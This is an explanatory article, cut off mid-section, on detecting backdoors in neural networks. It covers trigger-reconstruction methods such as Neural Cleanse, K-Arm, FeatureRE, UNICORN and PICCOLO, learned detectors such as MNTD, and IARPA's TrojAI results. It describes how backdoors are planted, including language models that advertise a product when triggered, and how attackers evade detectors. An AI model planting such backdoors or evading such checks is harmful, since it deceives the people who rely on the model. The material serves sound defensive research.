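# Detecting backdoored models by reconstructing the trigger or by training a classifier

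## Backdoored models and the inspector's problem

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, word or feature the attacker chose. On all other inputs the model behaves as its user expects. The threat arises because many organisations do not train the models they use. They pay a cloud service to train them, or they download a model from a public repository and adapt it. Either way, they must decide whether to trust a model without having seen how it was made.

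An inspector can check a model for a backdoor in two main ways. One is to search for a trigger, an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. The other is to train a classifier on many clean and backdoored models and use it to score the new model. The better choice depends partly on accuracy and partly on what the inspector will have to show other people afterwards.

### A stop sign with a sticker

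Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard example in *BadNets*. They used a detector that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. To plant the backdoor, they copied training images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the stop signs, relabelled those signs as speed limits, and trained the detector on both the originals and the altered copies. They did not change the network's architecture, which a customer would normally specify and could easily check. The backdoor was entirely in the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's answers.

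The backdoored detector had an average accuracy of 89.3% on ordinary test images, compared with 90.0% for one trained without the backdoor. It classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

An ordinary accuracy test misses the backdoor because the test images are clean and don't set it off. The customer measures the model's accuracy on held-out validation images and accepts the model if the figure is high enough. The small drop in accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor either. When the researchers used a picture of a flower as the trigger, the backdoored model scored 90.2%, slightly better than the model without a backdoor. Collecting more clean images would not help, and trying stickers at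 random is hopeless because the trigger could be anything. In an experiment on handwritten digits, for example, the same team used a single bright pixel in the corner of the image.

Retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor. The researchers took a backdoored US sign detector and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish images, as an unsuspecting user might do to adapt it to Swedish signs. The adapted model reached 74.9% accuracy on clean signs but only 61.6% on signs with the trigger. For a model adapted in the same way from a clean detector, accuracy fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

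### Judging a finished model

A defender who holds the training data can search it for poisoned examples, one who operates a deployed model can screen each incoming input for a trigger, and one who has only the finished model can test whether it contains a backdoor. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, call these dataset-level, input-level and model-level detection. Reconstructing the trigger and training a classifier are both methods of model-level detection.

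A customer often has to judge the model itself. The supplier may not release the training data, and some attackers leave that data alone and instead alter a published model and redistribute it. Screening inputs works only once the model is in use. The model can be inspected before then, but the result applies only to the model as delivered. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, describe attacks that flip bits of the weights in a running computer's memory, which no earlier inspection could catch.

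How much an inspector can do with a suspect model, meaning one that may or may not have a backdoor, depends on what else is available. The most basic difference is whether the inspector has the model's weights or can only send it queries. Anyone who downloads a model has its weights, but a customer who uses one through a cloud service may see only its outputs, typically a probability for each class.

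Most methods also need some clean data, that is, correctly labelled inputs that contain no trigger. The amount can be small. Xu and colleagues used a clean set 2% of the size of the suspect model's training set. They also compared the requirements of existing methods, which vary even within a family. Neural Cleanse, an early and influential trigger search, needs the weights and some clean data. DeepInspect, which also looks for triggers, needs neither. Xu and colleagues' own classifier needs clean data and query access but not the weights.

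Reference models are harder to obtain. These are models known to be clean or known to be backdoored, and a classifier learns from both kinds to recognize a backdoored model. The inspector has to train them unless someone has published a suitable collection.

Finally, an inspector may have a trusted copy of the base model. Many models are well-known public models that someone has fine-tuned, or trained a little further, for a new purpose. The inspector can subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and examine only what changed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, describes this as a large advantage. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so odd changes stand out. By contrast, two models trained from scratch start from different random values and end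 up with very different weights even when both are clean.

### Targets and triggers

The target output, or target class for a classifier, is the answer the attacker wants the model to give when the trigger is present. Backdoors differ in which inputs they redirect to this target.

| Kind of backdoor | Effect of the trigger | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| One-target | Inputs of every class receive the same chosen answer | Class-agnostic, universal, global |
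| Source-specific | Only inputs of a chosen class change, to a chosen answer | Class-specific, class-conditional |
| All-to-all | Every class changes, each to a different answer | |

The stop-sign attack is source-specific because the attacker relabelled only stop signs. For an all-to-all backdoor, Gu and colleagues trained a digit classifier to label each marked digit as the next one up, such as a 3 as a 4, and it did so more than 99% of the time. *BadNets* uses "single target" for an attack that makes the classifier label one particular digit as another, whereas Xu and colleagues use it for an attack that gives every class the same label.

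These differences affect detection because a defence that assumes a shortcut from every class to a single answer fails when no such shortcut exists. Xu and colleagues made this criticism of Neural Cleanse. Gao and colleagues observed that most published attacks and defences concern one-target backdoors. Source-specific backdoors take slightly more work to plant. The TrojAI testers also put the trigger on images of other classes and kept the correct labels, so that the model would learn to respond to the combination of trigger and class. Some of their triggers worked only in one part of the image or only in one colour.

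Triggers fall into a few types. A patch is a compact mark such as the yellow square. A filter changes the whole image, for instance by giving it a sepia tone, so any search for a small, localised mark will miss it. In text, the usual trigger is an inserted word or short phrase. Random words are unlikely to set off the backdoor by accident, but they look out of place. Common idioms are less noticeable, but an innocent user may activate the backdoor by typing one. A semantic trigger is a feature in the content, such as a red car in a photograph or a person wearing glasses. The attacker leaves the images unaltered and mislabels those that show the feature. In language models, the trigger can be a subject, so that any text about computer science, for example, activates the backdoor.

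The target output can also be something other than a wrong label. Reese and colleagues describe an object detector that failed to detect a zebra with a patch on it but detected every other zebra in the picture. They also trained language models that, when the input contained the trigger, answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a fictional product.

### A pattern or a score

Trigger reverse-engineering, or trigger inversion, searches for an input pattern that makes the suspect model misbehave. It gives the inspector a recovered trigger, the output it causes, and how often it works. The recovered trigger may not be the one the attacker used.

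A learned detector is a classifier trained on reference models. It takes a description of the suspect model, such as weight statistics or the model's outputs on a set of queries, and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. Methods that use only the parameters, without running the model, are called weight analysis.

The main argument for trigger search is that its evidence is interpretable. Evidence about a suspect model is interpretable here if it identifies the target output, shows a cause of the misbehaviour, and can be checked by someone who does not trust the detector. A bare score, such as 0.97, meets none of these conditions. Suppose instead that an inspector reports that a yellow square near the bottom of a stop sign makes the model answer "speed limit". This identifies the target, and the square is a cause because adding it changes the answer and removing it changes the answer back.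 The supplier or a regulator can paste the square onto new photographs and count the results without knowing how the inspector found it.

The definition does not require the pattern to be recognisable to a person. Reese and colleagues say that trigger recovery produces a "human-analyzable artifact", but add that recovered triggers often lack identifiable features. A smear of coloured pixels that reliably made a model classify stop signs as speed limit signs would meet the definition, although it would reveal little about what the attacker intended. The definition also does not require proof that anyone planted the behaviour, since a clean model can have exploitable weaknesses too.

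### Measuring a backdoor and measuring a detector

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target output. If 180 of 200 stop signs with stickers are classified as speed-limit signs, the rate is 90%. For backdoors with one target class, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) excludes images that already belong to that class, because an image of a speed-limit sign would otherwise count as a success even if the trigger did nothing.

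The remaining measures describe the detector. For example, a detector might score eight models, giving the four backdoored ones 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the four clean ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

An inspector who flags every model that scores above 0.5 catches three of the four backdoored models and wrongly flags one of the four clean ones. The false positive rate, the share of clean models that the inspector flags, is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 brings the rate down to zero, but then the inspector catches only two of the backdoored models.

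AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the backdoored model has the higher score in 13 of the 16 possible pairs of a backdoored and a clean model, so the AUC is 13/16, or 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Cross-entropy treats the scores as probabilities and penalises confident errors. If the detector assigns a probability *p* that a model has a backdoor, the penalty is −ln *p* when the model is backdoored and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is clean. The cross-entropy is the average penalty over all models, so lower is better. The eight scores above give 0.51, while answering 0.5 every time gives 0.69. Halving every score keeps the models in the same order, so the AUC stays at 0.81, but the cross-entropy rises to 0.70,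 slightly worse than answering 0.5 every time.

TrojAI first used cross-entropy as its main measure and found that early detectors were often right about which models had backdoors but gave badly calibrated probabilities. A detector that gives a clean model a 1.0 probability of having a backdoor receives an enormous penalty, while one that gives it 0.9 receives a penalty of only 2.3, although both reach the same wrong verdict. Teams spent much of their effort adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values. The programme later made AUC its main measure. Cross-entropy results from the early rounds therefore reflect calibration as well as the ability to tell clean models from backdoored ones.

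False positives were a major problem throughout the programme. Some clean models make many mistakes, and a model that keeps confusing two classes can look as if someone had tampered with it. Others have natural triggers, which are patterns that flip the model's output although nobody planted them. Gao and colleagues liken a related case, the universal adversarial patch, to a "ghost" backdoor. An attacker computes this patch to fool an honestly trained model on many different inputs. Unlike with a real backdoor, the attacker cannot choose what the patch looks like, and it usually succeeds less often.

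### The TrojAI programme

Much of the evidence on how detectors perform comes from TrojAI, a programme run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, began it in 2020, and extended it in 2022 to more kinds of model and to removing backdoors. The final report is dated 23 January 2026. From the start, TrojAI focused on finished models, on the grounds that organisations often acquire a model knowing little or nothing about how its supplier trained it.

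The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests in rounds. For each detection round, the testers built a collection of clean and backdoored models and usually divided it into three sets. They published the training set so that teams could develop detectors on it, and kept the test set on their own machines. They also withheld a holdout set, because teams could submit a new version about every twelve hours and might gradually tune their detectors to the test set by trial and error.

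Teams submitted their detectors as packaged software, and NIST ran each one in isolation with no network connection and posted the result on a public leaderboard. The teams never saw the test models, so they couldn't examine them by hand, and their detectors had to work without human help. Few other comparisons in the field offer the same protection against adjusting a detector until its results look good.

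Over the programme, the testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The early rounds dealt with image classification. Later rounds covered language tasks (such as judging the sentiment of a text), object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and finally large language models of up to 9 billion parameters.

The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 training models and 100 test models, while the language-model round of April 2024 had 12 of each. The reduction was partly deliberate because the testers wanted detectors that could work with few examples, and in some rounds they released only one clean and one backdoored model. Having so few examples severely handicaps learned detectors, which depend on reference models. Having fewer test models also makes the results coarser. If half of 12 test models have backdoors, the AUC is calculated from 36 clean-backdoored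 pairs, and one wrongly ordered pair changes it by almost 0.03.

The testers trained models from scratch where they could, because weight analysis is easier on fine-tuned copies of one public model. For object detection they used ready-made models, and for large language models fine-tuning was the only affordable option. They also excluded weak backdoors. In the April 2024 round, every trigger in a backdoored language model had to have an attack success rate above 95%, so the scores from that round apply to backdoors that nearly always work. The testers planted all of these backdoors themselves. When the programme's researchers tried their detection methods on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems up to the time of the final report.

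## The case for reconstructing the trigger

A one-target backdoor must send every image that contains the trigger to the same class. If the trigger is a sticker, the model must classify stop, yield and no-entry signs that carry it as speed limits, whatever else is in the photograph. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) describes this as a shortcut. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class, and moving an image from one region to another normally takes a large change. In a backdoored model, a small change moves an image from any region into the target class. An inspector can search for that change directly. If a much smaller change is enough to move images into one class than into any other, the model has a shortcut that the inspector can demonstrate.

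Supporters also value the search because it requires few assumptions. The finished model contains the shortcut whether the attacker poisoned the training data or altered the weights afterwards. The inspector also needs no reference models, and Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, consider it unrealistic to expect any in practice. Most searches need only ten or twenty clean images per class, but they take a lot of computing time. The pattern they return may also help to repair the model.

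### Optimising a mask and a pattern

Neural Cleanse represents a trigger by two grids of numbers, each the size of the image. The pattern, Δ, gives a colour for every pixel. The mask, *m*, gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern replaces the original. Together they turn an image *x* into the altered image

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

where the dot means multiplication pixel by pixel. A pixel with a mask value of 1 takes the pattern's colour, and one with a value of 0 keeps its own. If the original pixel has a brightness of 100 and the pattern 255, a mask value of 0.2 gives 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131. No real sticker works like that, but the in-between values let a computer adjust the mask gradually.

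For each class *t*, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ|*m*|

over the clean images. Here *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for the altered image, a probability for each class. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, here −ln of the probability that the model gives to class *t*. |*m*| is the size of the mask, the sum of all its values; a solid square of 4 × 4 pixels has a size of 16. The weight λ sets the price of size. If λ were zero, the search could simply cover every photograph with a picture of the target class. If it were very high, the search would return an almost empty mask that changed no answers. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images end up in class *t*.

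The computer finds the minimum by gradient descent. It starts from a mask and pattern, works out which small adjustment to each value would lower the total, makes those adjustments, and repeats. It does this for each class, so a ten-class model yields ten masks and ten patterns. Nearly every search succeeds, even on a clean model, because altering enough pixels will make the model classify any digit as a 7. A mask much smaller than the others is the sign of a backdoor.

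### Testing for an unusually small mask

Suppose the ten masks have sizes 60, 62, 65, 58, 70, 66, 61, 64, 59 and 12. The last looks suspicious, and Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD) to measure how suspicious it is. The median size is 61.5. The distances of the ten sizes from 61.5 are 1.5, 0.5, 3.5, 3.5, 8.5, 4.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 49.5, and the median of these distances, the MAD, is 3. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives about 4.45, which is comparable to a standard deviation for data that follow a bell curve. Each class's anomaly index is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by 4.45.

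The last class has an index of 49.5 / 4.45, or about 11.1. This is above the threshold of 2, so Neural Cleanse flags the model and identifies this class as the target. The next highest index is 1.9, for the class with a mask of 70. That class would not count as a target even if its index passed 2, because only small masks suggest a shortcut.

Using the standard deviation would make the last class stand out less. The ten sizes have a mean of 57.7 and a standard deviation of 15.6, so the last class would be only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. Its small mask inflates the standard deviation but barely affects the median distance.

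Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They planted four of the backdoors themselves, in a digit classifier, a traffic-sign classifier and two face recognisers, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image. The other two models were face recognisers from an earlier paper, with triggers that covered 7%. Every backdoored model had a class with an anomaly index above 3, and no clean model had one above 2. The method identified the correct target class in all six backdoored models, and each reconstructed trigger worked on more than 97.5% of images, slightly more often than the original trigger.

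It also flagged some classes that were not the target. In a face recogniser with 1,283 people, 23 passed the threshold along with the real target. On a bell curve, about 2% of values lie far enough below the median to pass, so a model with over a thousand classes may well have some by chance.

Six models is a small sample, and all of them had one target and one fixed patch. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that Neural Cleanse classified only 72% of the models correctly in the first TrojAI round, a much larger and more varied collection, where guessing would have been right about half the time.

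### When no mask stands out

Some of these errors come from the comparison between classes. A large trigger needs a large mask, which may be no smaller than the masks for the clean classes. Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged the white square on traffic signs from 4 × 4 pixels to 16 × 16, in images of 32 × 32. Once the square was bigger than 14 × 14, about a fifth of the image, its mask no longer stood out. The limit depends on how hard it is to make the model predict the clean classes. It was 39% of the image for the model that recognises 1,283 faces, but 18% for the one that recognises ten digits. A person would easily notice a square that large, but an attacker might find a large trigger that is harder to notice.

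An attacker can also plant many backdoors, each with its own target. If five of ten classes had masks of 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 and the other five had masks of 58, 60, 61, 62 and 65, the median would be 36.5, between the two groups. All ten sizes would be roughly equally far from it, so no class would have an index above 1. The test worked with up to three infected digits out of ten, and became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 traffic signs were infected. The searches still recovered the right trigger for every infected sign, and all of these signs had smaller masks than the clean ones. A person who looked at the recovered triggers could have spotted the backdoors that the statistical test missed.

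With only two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, the test cannot work. The median lies halfway between the two mask sizes, so the MAD equals the distance from either mask size to the median. Both classes therefore always get an index of 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67, whether the masks have sizes 60 and 61 or 60 and 2. The test is little better with three classes. Masks of 12, 60 and 100 give the smallest an index of only 0.8, so the test misses a probable backdoor. Masks of 50, 60 and 61 give the smallest an index of 6.7, so the test flags it even though it is only slightly smaller than the others.

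Later methods mostly replace this comparison with a fixed standard. K-Arm, Shen and colleagues' method, flags a TrojAI model if the search finds any working trigger with a mask smaller than 300. This rule works for a model with any number of classes, but someone has to choose the threshold. Shen and colleagues set it at 350 for another set of models, and tested a range of thresholds on 20 clean and 20 backdoored models. Trigger search may not need labelled models in principle, but tuning it well can require some.

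A different problem is that one search can miss triggers when several lead to the same target. Wang, Yao and colleagues used nine triggers, each a white square in a different position on a traffic sign, and any one of them made the model give the target answer. One run of Neural Cleanse found only one trigger, since the search stops at a single solution for each class. That is enough to flag the model, but blocking that trigger would leave the other eight working. Wang, Yao and colleagues needed three rounds of searching and retraining to bring the success rate of all nine below 5%.

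### From classes to pairs of classes

A source-specific backdoor undermines the search. A small pattern that works only on stop signs fails on the other images, so the search rejects it and returns a mask about as large as it would for a clean model.

The remedy is to search separately for each pair of a source class and a target class, using only clean images of the source. Wang, Yao and colleagues tried this on one digit classifier and detected its backdoor. Xiang and colleagues based their method on pairs. Their trigger is a set of amounts to add to the pixel values, without a mask. These amounts start at zero and grow until a chosen share of the source images, such as 80%, reach the target class. A ten-class model has 90 ordered pairs, so the method produces 90 of these patterns.

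Xiang and colleagues then ask how likely a clean model would be to produce a pattern as small as the smallest one. They take the reciprocal of each pattern's size, so that suspicious pairs have high values. A backdoor with one target can affect at most nine of the 90 pairs, so they set aside the nine highest values and fit a statistical distribution to the other 81, correcting for having left out the highest ones. They use this distribution to calculate the probability that the highest of 90 values would be at least as high as the one they observed. If they flag a model only when this probability is below 5%, they should flag about 5% of clean models by mistake, provided the distribution fits. They also adjust for pairs that the model already tends to confuse, since even a small pattern can change how it classifies those images.

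Searching by pairs can also reveal an all-to-all backdoor. In the classifier that labels each marked digit as the next one up, ten of the 90 pairs have a shortcut. FeatureRE, a later method that searches by pairs, detected nine of ten models with this kind of backdoor and wrongly flagged one of ten clean models.

The drawback is the computing time. Neural Cleanse took about 15 seconds per class on the recogniser with 1,283 faces, a total of 5.2 hours, and could take up to 17 days on larger models, even without searching by pairs of classes. A model with 23 classes has 506 pairs, and one with 1,000 classes has 999,000. Shen and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a 23-class model in 15 hours.

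### Choosing where to search next

An inspector can save time by running every search briefly, then finishing only the most promising ones. On the large face recogniser, this cut the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and still found the right target. But it is risky because the target class may not look promising at first. In one TrojAI model, the target's mask was still larger than most of the others after ten steps, so an inspector who kept only the five smallest of 14 would have dropped it.

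K-Arm makes this choice repeatedly. It borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must keep deciding which of several slot machines to play. Here each "arm" is a class or a pair of classes. The program first spends two short rounds on every arm, looking for a trigger and then a smaller one. After that it works on one arm at a time. In 70% of rounds it picks the arm with the best record, based on how fast the arm's mask has shrunk and how small it now is. In the other 30% it picks an arm at random, so it can still return to one whose mask shrank slowly at first. It stops when it finds a small enough trigger or runs out of time.

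Pre-screening and a symmetry check both make a large difference. Pre-screening drops unlikely target classes before the search begins. A model that has learned to give the target answer for many kinds of poisoned image tends to rank the target class fairly high on clean images too, so the program keeps only classes that often rank in the top quarter. On a model with 1,000 classes, this left about 20. The symmetry check helps distinguish planted backdoors from natural triggers, which are patterns that flip a clean model's answer. When two signs look alike, small patterns can turn either one into the other, whereas a planted backdoor usually makes only one direction easy.

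Shen and colleagues compared the versions on 3,231 models from the first four TrojAI rounds. The table gives the share of correct verdicts and the average time per model.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72%, 624 s | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s |
| Neural Cleanse, stopping most searches early | 71%, 508 s | 51%, 3,708 s | 58%, 3,483 s | 55%, 3,210 s |
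| K-Arm | 90%, 276 s | 76%, 1,957 s | 79%, 1,740 s | 82%, 1,624 s |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | | 75%, 141 s | 79%, 166 s | 80%, 111 s |
| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry check | | 89%, 341 s | 91%, 291 s | 89%, 204 s |

K-Arm is reported to be 1.8 to 10.8 times faster than its fastest competitor in each round. For rounds 2 to 4, those figures come from the version without the symmetry check, which was right only 75% to 80% of the time. The most accurate version was 2.6 to 4.9 times faster than the competitor, which still saves a lot of time.

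K-Arm was also more accurate than the exhaustive search it replaced. Neural Cleanse runs a full optimization for every class, including clean ones, and sometimes finds a natural trigger small enough to look planted. K-Arm stops optimizing for most clean classes before that happens.

K-Arm's gain over Neural Cleanse was greatest on models with 1,000 classes. For one-target backdoors, K-Arm classified all 14 test models correctly and took under four minutes for each, compared with about two and a half days for Neural Cleanse. For source-specific backdoors, it classified all 13 models correctly in a little over an hour each, while Neural Cleanse took two weeks for a single model.

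The method still missed some backdoors. In a sample of 100 backdoored models from each round, the true target had the smallest mask only about 90% of the time. An attacker can also undermine the pre-screening step by training the model to rank the target class low on clean images. In a test on ten models, this cut the detection rate from 100% to 70%, and a stronger version of the attack cut it to 40%. The attack also lowered ordinary accuracy from 80% to 71%, and to 66% in the stronger version, a loss that a customer would probably notice.

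### Triggers that change the whole image

A mask-and-pattern search assumes that the trigger is a fixed set of pixels. Photo filters and WaNet, an attack that warps the image very slightly, break this assumption. No single pattern reproduces either effect, because the change to each pixel depends on the original image. When researchers planted a filter backdoor in 20 models, Neural Cleanse detected two and K-Arm detected none.

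Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, look for regularity inside the network instead. An image classifier turns pixels into features, the internal numbers that its last layers use to work out an answer. They found that in backdoored models the trigger pushes a small group of features to nearly the same values in every image, even if it changes the pixels differently in each one.

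The FeatureRE method searches jointly for a small neural network that alters images, acting as the trigger, and a mask that marks the features the backdoor uses. The search averages the values of the marked features across the altered images, copies these averages into the features of clean images, and tries to make the model give the target answer. The altered images must resemble the originals, the marked features must have similar values across the altered images, and the mask can cover only about 5% of the features. FeatureRE flags the model if the copied features produce the target answer more than 80% of the time.

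In tests on small colour photographs, with 20 clean and 20 backdoored models for each attack, FeatureRE correctly classified 98% of the models for patches, 93% for filters and 93% for WaNet. K-Arm, an older method designed to find patches, did slightly better on them, at 100%, but scored 50% on filters and 73% on WaNet. On an attack that generates a different trigger for each image, FeatureRE scored 95% and K-Arm 55%.

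A search that can alter the whole image has more freedom to find a change that fools a clean model, so it needs a limit on how far the altered images can differ from the originals. When Wang, Mei and colleagues relaxed this limit in their method, FeatureRE, it caught all 20 backdoored models but wrongly flagged three of the 20 clean ones. When they tightened it, FeatureRE flagged no clean models but missed two backdoored ones. They also attacked their own method by training backdoored models to mix the trigger's features with ordinary ones. FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell to 65%, and the models' accuracy on clean images fell from 94% to 87%.

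UNICORN, from an overlapping team, keeps the mask and pattern but applies them to a different description of the image. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, define the altered image as

*x*′ = φ⁻¹((1 − *m*) · φ(*x*) + *m* · Δ)

where φ translates the image into some other set of numbers and φ⁻¹ translates it back. If φ does nothing, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. If φ separated the colours of an image from its shapes, a sepia filter would become a simple replacement of the colour values. Nobody has to guess the right translation in advance, because the search learns φ and φ⁻¹, as two neural networks, along with the mask and pattern.

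This gives the search even more freedom than FeatureRE has, so it is again constrained. Translating an image and translating it back must nearly restore the original, the mask may cover only about 10% of the translated image, and the altered image must look similar to the original. The last condition uses the same regularity as FeatureRE. Once the trigger's features are present, replacing the other features with those of a different image must not change the model's answer. Without this condition, the average success rate of the recovered triggers in one set of models fell from 94% to 65%.

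The triggers UNICORN recovered worked on an average of 95.6% of images across eight attacks and nine network designs. That figure alone does not show that UNICORN can detect backdoors, because such a flexible search might find equally good triggers in clean models. A separate test checked for this using 20 clean and 20 backdoored models for each of three attacks. It flagged any model in which the search found a trigger that worked more than 90% of the time.

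| Method | Patch | Photo filter | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 95% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| K-Arm | 100% | 50% | 72.5% |
| UNICORN | 95% | 97.5% | 92.5% |

UNICORN and Neural Cleanse each wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean models, but UNICORN took 2.7 times as long to run. Adding only the condition on features to Neural Cleanse raised its accuracy on filters from 52.5% to 55%, which suggests that most of UNICORN's advantage on filters comes from the learned translation.

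Both methods recover the trigger as a program that alters images, rather than a sticker that an inspector can print out. A supplier can still test the program on new photographs, though what it does may be harder to describe.

### Making text searchable

Gradient descent needs values that it can change a little at a time, such as the brightness of a pixel. It can't move gradually from "fine" to "good", because there is no continuous range of words between them. A language model breaks each word into one or more tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token. A search can adjust these numbers freely because everything after the lookup is continuous, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any word. Liu, Shen and colleagues give an example in *PICCOLO* from a TrojAI model whose trigger was the word "immensity". A search found a list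 of numbers that changed the model's answer on all 20 test sentences. The real word closest to those numbers, "lankan", changed the answer on only a quarter of them.

Another approach is to give each token a probability and adjust the probabilities, so that the search can shift gradually from a blend of tokens towards one of them. In the same model, "immensity" consists of three tokens, "im", "men" and "sity". A search for three tokens ended with "im", "van" and "duty", which do not form a word and worked only 70% of the time. Each token had improved the result on its own, but no small adjustment led to the right combination. The search had reached a local optimum, a solution better than everything close to it but worse than the best one.

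PICCOLO assigns the probabilities to whole words. For each unknown word in the trigger, it keeps a probability for each of the roughly 7,000 words in its dictionary. A fixed table converts these into probabilities for tokens, so the probabilities of "im", "men" and "sity" rise and fall together. With this change, the search found "immensity". When Liu and colleagues went back to searching by token, PICCOLO's accuracy on the test models of TrojAI's sixth round fell from 91% to 82%.

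Local optima can trap an image search too. Reese and colleagues report one explanation from the TrojAI programme for why gradient descent still finds triggers as often as it does. A backdoored model's output often changes little when an input containing the trigger varies slightly. Many approximations of the trigger therefore also work, which gives the search a larger target. By the same reasoning, a backdoor that responded only to an exact trigger would be harder to find.

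How the probabilities change during the search also matters. They must add up to one, but PICCOLO enforces this only every 30 steps, because enforcing it at every step kept the real trigger words from standing out. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-Scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen and colleagues, 2022) gradually lowers the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probabilities spread over the options. The search can explore blends of tokens at first but then has to settle on real ones.

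DistilBERT and GPT are general language models that developers adapt to tasks such as classifying reviews. On the sixth-round test models, PICCOLO correctly classified 92% of those built on DistilBERT and 90% of those built on GPT, compared with 65% and 75% for a search by token. PICCOLO came first on the leaderboards for the sixth and seventh rounds, with AUCs of 0.94 and 0.92.

The method's dictionary is an obvious weakness. When Liu and colleagues used trigger words outside its 7,000 words, the method detected only 53% to 58% of backdoored models. Larger dictionaries that included the trigger words restored the rate to between 83% and 87%, but used more computer memory.

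Long trigger phrases are even harder to reconstruct. In one model the trigger had seven words, and no single word or pair of them reliably changed the answer. Three of the words together did, but the search ranked one of them 330th, and an inspector could not try every three-word combination of the top 330. So when no word or pair works at least 90% of the time, PICCOLO runs another test. It inserts a likely trigger word into some ordinary sentences, finds which of the model's internal numbers indicate that the word is present, and measures how much each of those numbers can influence the model's answer. If the numbers that best indicate the word also strongly influence the answer, the model is unusually sensitive to that word. For the model with the seven-word trigger, the word "belief" scored 193, above the threshold of 170, while the most likely word in a clean model scored no more than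 119.

Without this test, PICCOLO's accuracy in the sixth round fell from 91% to 77%, which means many of its correct verdicts depend on the test. For a model flagged this way, the inspector has a suspicious word and a score above a threshold, but no trigger that reliably works. A supplier who disputed the verdict could not check it by typing the word into a few reviews.

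## The case for a learned detector

Every trigger search starts from an assumption about what a trigger looks like. Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch, and PICCOLO looks for words in its dictionary. Even UNICORN limits how far the altered image may differ from the original. An attacker who knows the assumption can choose a trigger that violates it.

Planting a backdoor alters a model's weights, which may affect its answers even when the trigger is absent. A classifier trained on many clean and backdoored models could learn to recognise these changes without anyone having to describe them. The inspector would not need to know the trigger, the target class, or whether there is more than one target. Most of the work is done before the inspection, so checking another model takes little extra work.

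### Training a classifier on models

Xu and colleagues designed Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) for inspectors who can query a model but cannot see its weights. The inspector first trains clean reference models for the same task as the suspect model. In an experiment on small colour photographs, the inspector had 2% of the training images (1,000 pictures) and the attacker had 50%. With so little data, the inspector's models classified only 39% of test images correctly, compared with 61% for the clean suspect models. They are still useful because MNTD's classifier only has to learn how a backdoor changes a model.

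Backdoored reference models are harder to make because the inspector doesn't know what the attacker did. MNTD's solution is "jumbo learning", which draws attacks at random from a broad distribution. Each attack changes an image *x* and its label *y* to

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · ((1 − α)*t* + α*x*) and *y*′ = *y*ₜ

As in Neural Cleanse, *m* is a mask, but here its values are only 0 or 1. The trigger's pattern is *t*, its transparency is α, and the target class is *y*ₜ. If α is 0, the trigger is an opaque patch. If the mask covers the whole image and α is 0.9, the trigger is a faint overlay. A pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern value of 255 then becomes 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 255 = 115.5.

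For each backdoored reference model, a program picks these settings at random, adds the trigger to between 5% and 50% of the training images, and trains the model on the result. In the image experiments, about four-fifths of the masks were squares of 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels, and the others covered the whole image. The same procedure works for other data, such as sound recordings, where the trigger is a short stretch of signal, and film reviews, where it is one or two random words. Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 backdoored and 2,048 clean reference models for each task.

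### Ten tuned queries

The classifier needs a description of each model in a standard form. MNTD sends every model the same *k* queries and joins the answers into one list:

*R*(*f*) = [*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …, *f*(*x*ₖ)]

Each output *f*(*x*) contains one number per class, so ten queries to a ten-class model give a list of 100 numbers. A small neural network, META, turns the list into a score.

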